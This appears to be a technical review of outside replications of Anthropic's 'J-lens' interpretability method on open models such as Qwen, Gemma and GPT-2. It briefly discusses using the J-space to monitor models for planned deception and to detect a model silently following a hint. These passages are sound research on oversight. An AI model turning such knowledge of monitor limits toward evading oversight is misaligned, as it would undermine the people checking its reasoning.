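The most important result is for two-step questions, where the comparison that counted against the simpler explanation in Claude gave the opposite result in Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to possible mistakes by his group or to Qwen's weaker abilities. These explanations are reasonable, but the replication still provides better evidence that the lens can read Qwen's activations than that Qwen reasons with what the lens finds.

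The small number of prompts is probably not the cause. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted a similar lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images and text, using between 1 and 1,000 prompts. The broad difference between early and late layers was visible with one prompt, and the pattern with 100 prompts closely resembled the pattern with 1,000.

### Five findings out of six

*JLence*, a public code repository, rebuilt the method from a blog post's description and applied it to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion. It reports that five of six findings reproduced. Three remain after excluding a check that the code computes the lens correctly and a finding about what models "want" or "fear", which the repository describes as anecdotal.

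The first of these comes from a single prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the largest Gemma model, with 42 layers, the J-lens ranked Paris first by layer 25, with France close behind. The logit lens did not rank Paris first until layer 31. The second roughly divides the layers into three zones, based on how often each lens agrees with the model's own prediction.

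The third finding is that swapping the vector for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency together. As a control, *JLence* applied the same swap to a question about Germany. The probability of "Beijing" was only about 0.005 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen but rose to 0.72 in the largest Gemma model, where the "France" vector seems to stand for something closer to "European country".

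Selectivity was the finding that did not reproduce, and it is central to the claim that the J-space has a role of its own. Swapping Spanish for French changed the language the models named, but it also made them continue a Spanish text in French, whereas Claude's continuation had stayed in Spanish. *JLence* also removed 40 J-space directions from the largest Gemma model and compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size.

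| Directions removed | Change in multi-step reasoning | Change in automatic abilities |
|---|---|---|
| J-space | −35.6% | −17.4% |
| Random | −31.8% | −42.9% |

*JLence* concludes that the effect is not selective, because removing the J-space directions hurt reasoning about as much as removing random ones. The table supports that comparison. But it also shows that removing the J-space directions hurt reasoning twice as much as automatic abilities, while removing random directions hurt automatic abilities more. This difference is consistent with what Gurnee and colleagues reported, so I would call the result mixed.

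The test also removed one fixed set of directions from every input, whereas they removed the ten strongest vectors at each position. A closer version on the two Qwen models did no better, and the random control caused at least as much damage. The language swap may have been too strong, since Neuronpedia found that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models and need fewer layers there. *JLence* applied its swap to 16 layers of the largest Gemma model.

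### A failure on GPT-2

Another attempt compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 and found the J-lens worse at almost every layer. It fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences, then on 150, and tested it on 60 new prompts. The main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. In GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium, with 355 million, it did worse at 22 of 23 and practically tied at the other. Fitting on more sequences made little difference. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average rank the J-lens gave that token in the early layers of GPT-2 small from about 8,300 to 400, which was still far worse than the logit lens.

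This measure cannot test the claim about the J-space. In the original comparison, the J-lens was also the worst at predicting the next token, though it was the best at finding concepts that the model used but did not state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, show how both can be true. They fitted a lens to Qwen3.6-27B with 1,000 prompts. At 39 layers from the output, its top token matched the model's final prediction only 2 per cent of the time. Yet on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the same lens recovered "Italy". They explain that across many layers, the effects of most directions vary from prompt to prompt and cancel in the average, while those of a few concept directions stay consistent.

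The GPT-2 attempt also used a fairer measure, how well each lens predicted the next five tokens. The J-lens is meant to predict upcoming tokens, but it did worse on this measure too. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it was worse by 8 to 9 nats per token, so it typically gave the correct token a probability thousands of times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was 5 nats for the first token and about 7 for the others. These results are evidence against using the lens to forecast text in these models, but they don't test whether it detects unspoken concepts, because most upcoming words are ordinary continuations.

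*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) suggests one reason for such poor forecasts. The derivatives are concentrated in a small share of position pairs, mainly those that pair a position with itself or include one of a few particular positions. The paper treats the other pairs as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average.

Model size also affects how well the J-lens works. GPT-2 small may be too weak to work out an unstated intermediate result in a single pass, which would leave little for the lens to find. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens agreed with the model's prediction 10.7 per cent of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7 per cent for the logit lens. The GPT-2 failure is therefore a reason for caution with small models, but it is only weak evidence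 about large ones.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel criticises the comparison because Anthropic's own report says the logit lens captures much of the same structure, according to *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, a newsletter article that summarises his argument. This is a good argument against naming the space after the Jacobian, but it is not evidence against the structure itself, since a pattern that two lenses both find is less likely to come from the peculiarities of one. The two lenses are not fully independent, though, because both end with the model's unembedding matrix.

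### Who did what to whom

"The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts in different roles. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the J-space records the difference, and is the most carefully controlled outside test so far. It used 2,400 sentences per model, built from three pairs of nouns and four constructions, so that neither word order nor the passive voice could reveal which noun had which role.

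They first trained linear classifiers to tell whether a noun was acting or being acted upon. The table shows their accuracy at the end of the sentence, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The J-space component used 16 vectors per activation.

| Model | Whole stream | Stream without its J-space component | Random 16-dimensional subspace | J-space component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98.9% | 98.4% | 64.3% | 58.7% |
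| Gemma-3-12B | 97.5% | 94.9% | 58.9% | 57.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 97.8% | 97.4% | 59.0% | 57.4% |

The J-space contains no more role information than a random slice of similar size. Its slightly lower score is less informative, because the random directions were the same for every sentence, while the J-space component drew on different vectors each time, which makes it harder for a linear classifier to use. The high scores in the first two columns hold only within familiar noun pairs. On a new pair at this position, the classifier scored 28.3 per cent even with the whole stream, which is worse than guessing.

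Dawlah and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at the noun itself. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy at identifying who did what fell from 99 to 74 per cent, while removing a random subspace barely lowered it. The model could still match a participant to a description of their profession 92 per cent of the time, so the drop was not simply due to losing information about the nouns. The removal barely affected Qwen3.6-27B. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell on both tasks, so the result is weak evidence about roles in particular.

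In a third experiment, they pushed activations along directions for the two roles. This shifted the answers of two of the three models, but it affected the assignment of roles no more than control pushes did. That null result is hard to interpret because a basic check of the method failed. Swapping the J-lens vectors for two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", raised the probability of the other noun by less than half a percentage point in every model. They edited only one layer, which may have been too weak.

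The classifier result matters most for monitoring a model through its J-space, because a list containing "model", "user" and "deceive" does not show who plans to deceive whom.

### How much depends on the settings

The pursuit method returns as many vectors as researchers request, so they must decide which ones count. Wang and Reid count a token as present if it is among the first 25 selected and its weight exceeds 5 per cent of the activation's length. By this rule, unspoken concepts were absent below layer 20 in Qwen3.6-27B. The weight condition produced this absence, and without it the early layers would not have looked empty. In one of their other models, the contrast between the middle layers and the rest weakened when they selected 50 vectors. The broad pattern does not depend on selecting exactly 25, but no outside study has found a natural number at which to stop.

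The choice of random directions matters more. J-lens vectors already tend to lie along directions that later layers amplify, so arbitrary random directions are a weak baseline. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* adds that the averaging selects for large and consistent effects, and that directions selected this way can account for any share of the activations' variance. A small share therefore doesn't make the directions special either.

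A better control would replace each token's row w_q in the unembedding matrix with a random vector r_q that has the same overall statistics, and then use J_ℓᵀ r_q in place of J_ℓᵀ w_q. This would keep the amplification but remove the link to vocabulary. If the new vectors fit activations and disrupted reasoning just as well, that link would add nothing. None of the outside studies described here ran this control.

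Common tokens can also appear in a reading for reasons unrelated to the activation. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and in the GPT-2 experiment this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it made both lenses look much worse but did not change which was better. Qwen and Gemma don't add this fixed amount, but tokens with longer unembedding vectors still tend to get more extreme scores. Nanda suspects that this partly explains why English words rank so highly in multilingual prompts. Gradient pursuit scales all vectors to the same length before comparing them, so vector length should affect it less than it affects a simple ranking.

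*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language model agents that give in to a majority, corrects the rate at which a concept appears among the top 100 tokens by subtracting the rate for a control concept. For names that need several tokens, it looks up the first token of each main word and keeps the best rank. This is practical but could give a name a high rank because of an unrelated word that starts with the same token.

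*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists single-token vocabulary as the first limitation of the J-lens, and Nanda's group found an example of what this limitation can hide. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". This token and three similar ones appeared in J-lens readings of puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry, where the kind of text was unclear. Pushing activations away from these tokens' vectors made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The evidence is preliminary, with only two prompts per category, and removing the vectors had little effect. An English-language model might well have a similar internal state, but that state falls outside the J-space if the model's vocabulary has no single token for the phrase.

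### Whether 25 vectors mean 25 contents

Dehaene and Naccache think the estimate of 25 active concepts is probably too high. People can hold only three or four items in working memory, and global workspace theory calls for a narrow bottleneck. They argue that many of the 25 tokens are redundant or describe different aspects of one object or scene, so the true content may be closer to a single state of mind. The word-list experiments of Gurnee and colleagues also suggest a lower number.

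The same redundancy appears in outside data. Wang and Reid found that both the English and the Chinese token for Italy were active in Qwen on the boot riddle. In a token count, these would be two contents, although both mean Italy.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 25 active vectors of length 1 form five groups of five, with a cosine of 0.9 within each group and 0 between groups. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of their inner products, a standard measure of the effective number of dimensions is

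(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i².

Each group has one eigenvalue of 4.6 and four of 0.1, which gives 625/106, or about 6. With a cosine of 0.5 within groups, the result is 12.5. Nobody has published this number for real J-space readings, and it would not settle the question, because "spider", "web" and "legs" can have perpendicular vectors and still describe one scene.

Dehaene and Naccache also adopt the term "sparse subframe", mainly to contrast the J-space with the brain. Their theory predicts that the brain has specialised neurons for the workspace, whereas in a language model the same units carry both the J-space and everything else. Used this way, the term means only that the J-space is a set of directions indexed by tokens, which need not belong to a larger frame of features. They add that sparse concepts can share dimensions "without interference", which is too strong, since interference can be small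 enough to tolerate but rarely disappears.

### Three conclusions that need different evidence

There is good evidence that the lens is useful, much weaker evidence that it has found a special part of the model, and much weaker evidence still that its vectors are the model's own features.

The lens is useful for suggesting what a model might be processing. It takes little compute, works on several families of open models, and finds unstated concepts earlier than the logit lens does in all but the smallest models. Nanda plans to use it on Google's Gemini models, mainly to generate hypotheses that other methods would then check. One reader of his review reported a small preregistered test that supports this caution. The lens partly detected when a model had silently followed a hint, scoring 0.746, but a method that used only the words in the transcript scored 0.690, a difference smaller than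 the margin set in advance.

The evidence for a distinct causal role is good for Claude and patchy for other models. One of the best results came from an outside suggestion, although Gurnee and colleagues ran the test. Dehaene and Naccache describe passages that hint at a concept, such as France, without naming it. The model had to either name the concept or give a different example of the same kind. When the researchers removed the concept's J-lens vector in the early layers of the J-space's range, the model could still name the concept when asked, but it also named it about five times as often when it was supposed to give a different example. If the vector only promoted the word "France", removing it should have made "France" less likely. Removal did have that effect in the later layers.

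Outside tests of selectivity in open models disagree. Wang and Reid ran a broad set of the original experiments on two small models that apply the same layers repeatedly, and report that both use their J-space selectively. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing J-lens vectors damaged role assignment, while a random control of similar strength had almost no effect. But the same test found no such damage in Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the same size, and the *JLence* results are mixed at best. The open models are weaker than Claude, and the tests often used fewer layers or different sets of directions, so these failures do not refute the claim, which for now rests mainly on Anthropic's own experiments.

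Little evidence supports the claim that J-lens vectors are a subset of the model's own features. A concept can have several vectors in different languages or none at all, and in one model the vector for France also acted on Germany. We would expect this if the vectors were approximations that point near some of the model's features, as Nanda proposes. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to identify the features by a method that does not use the vocabulary and then find that J-lens vectors match them one to one. The partial comparison with autoencoder latents is evidence against such a match.
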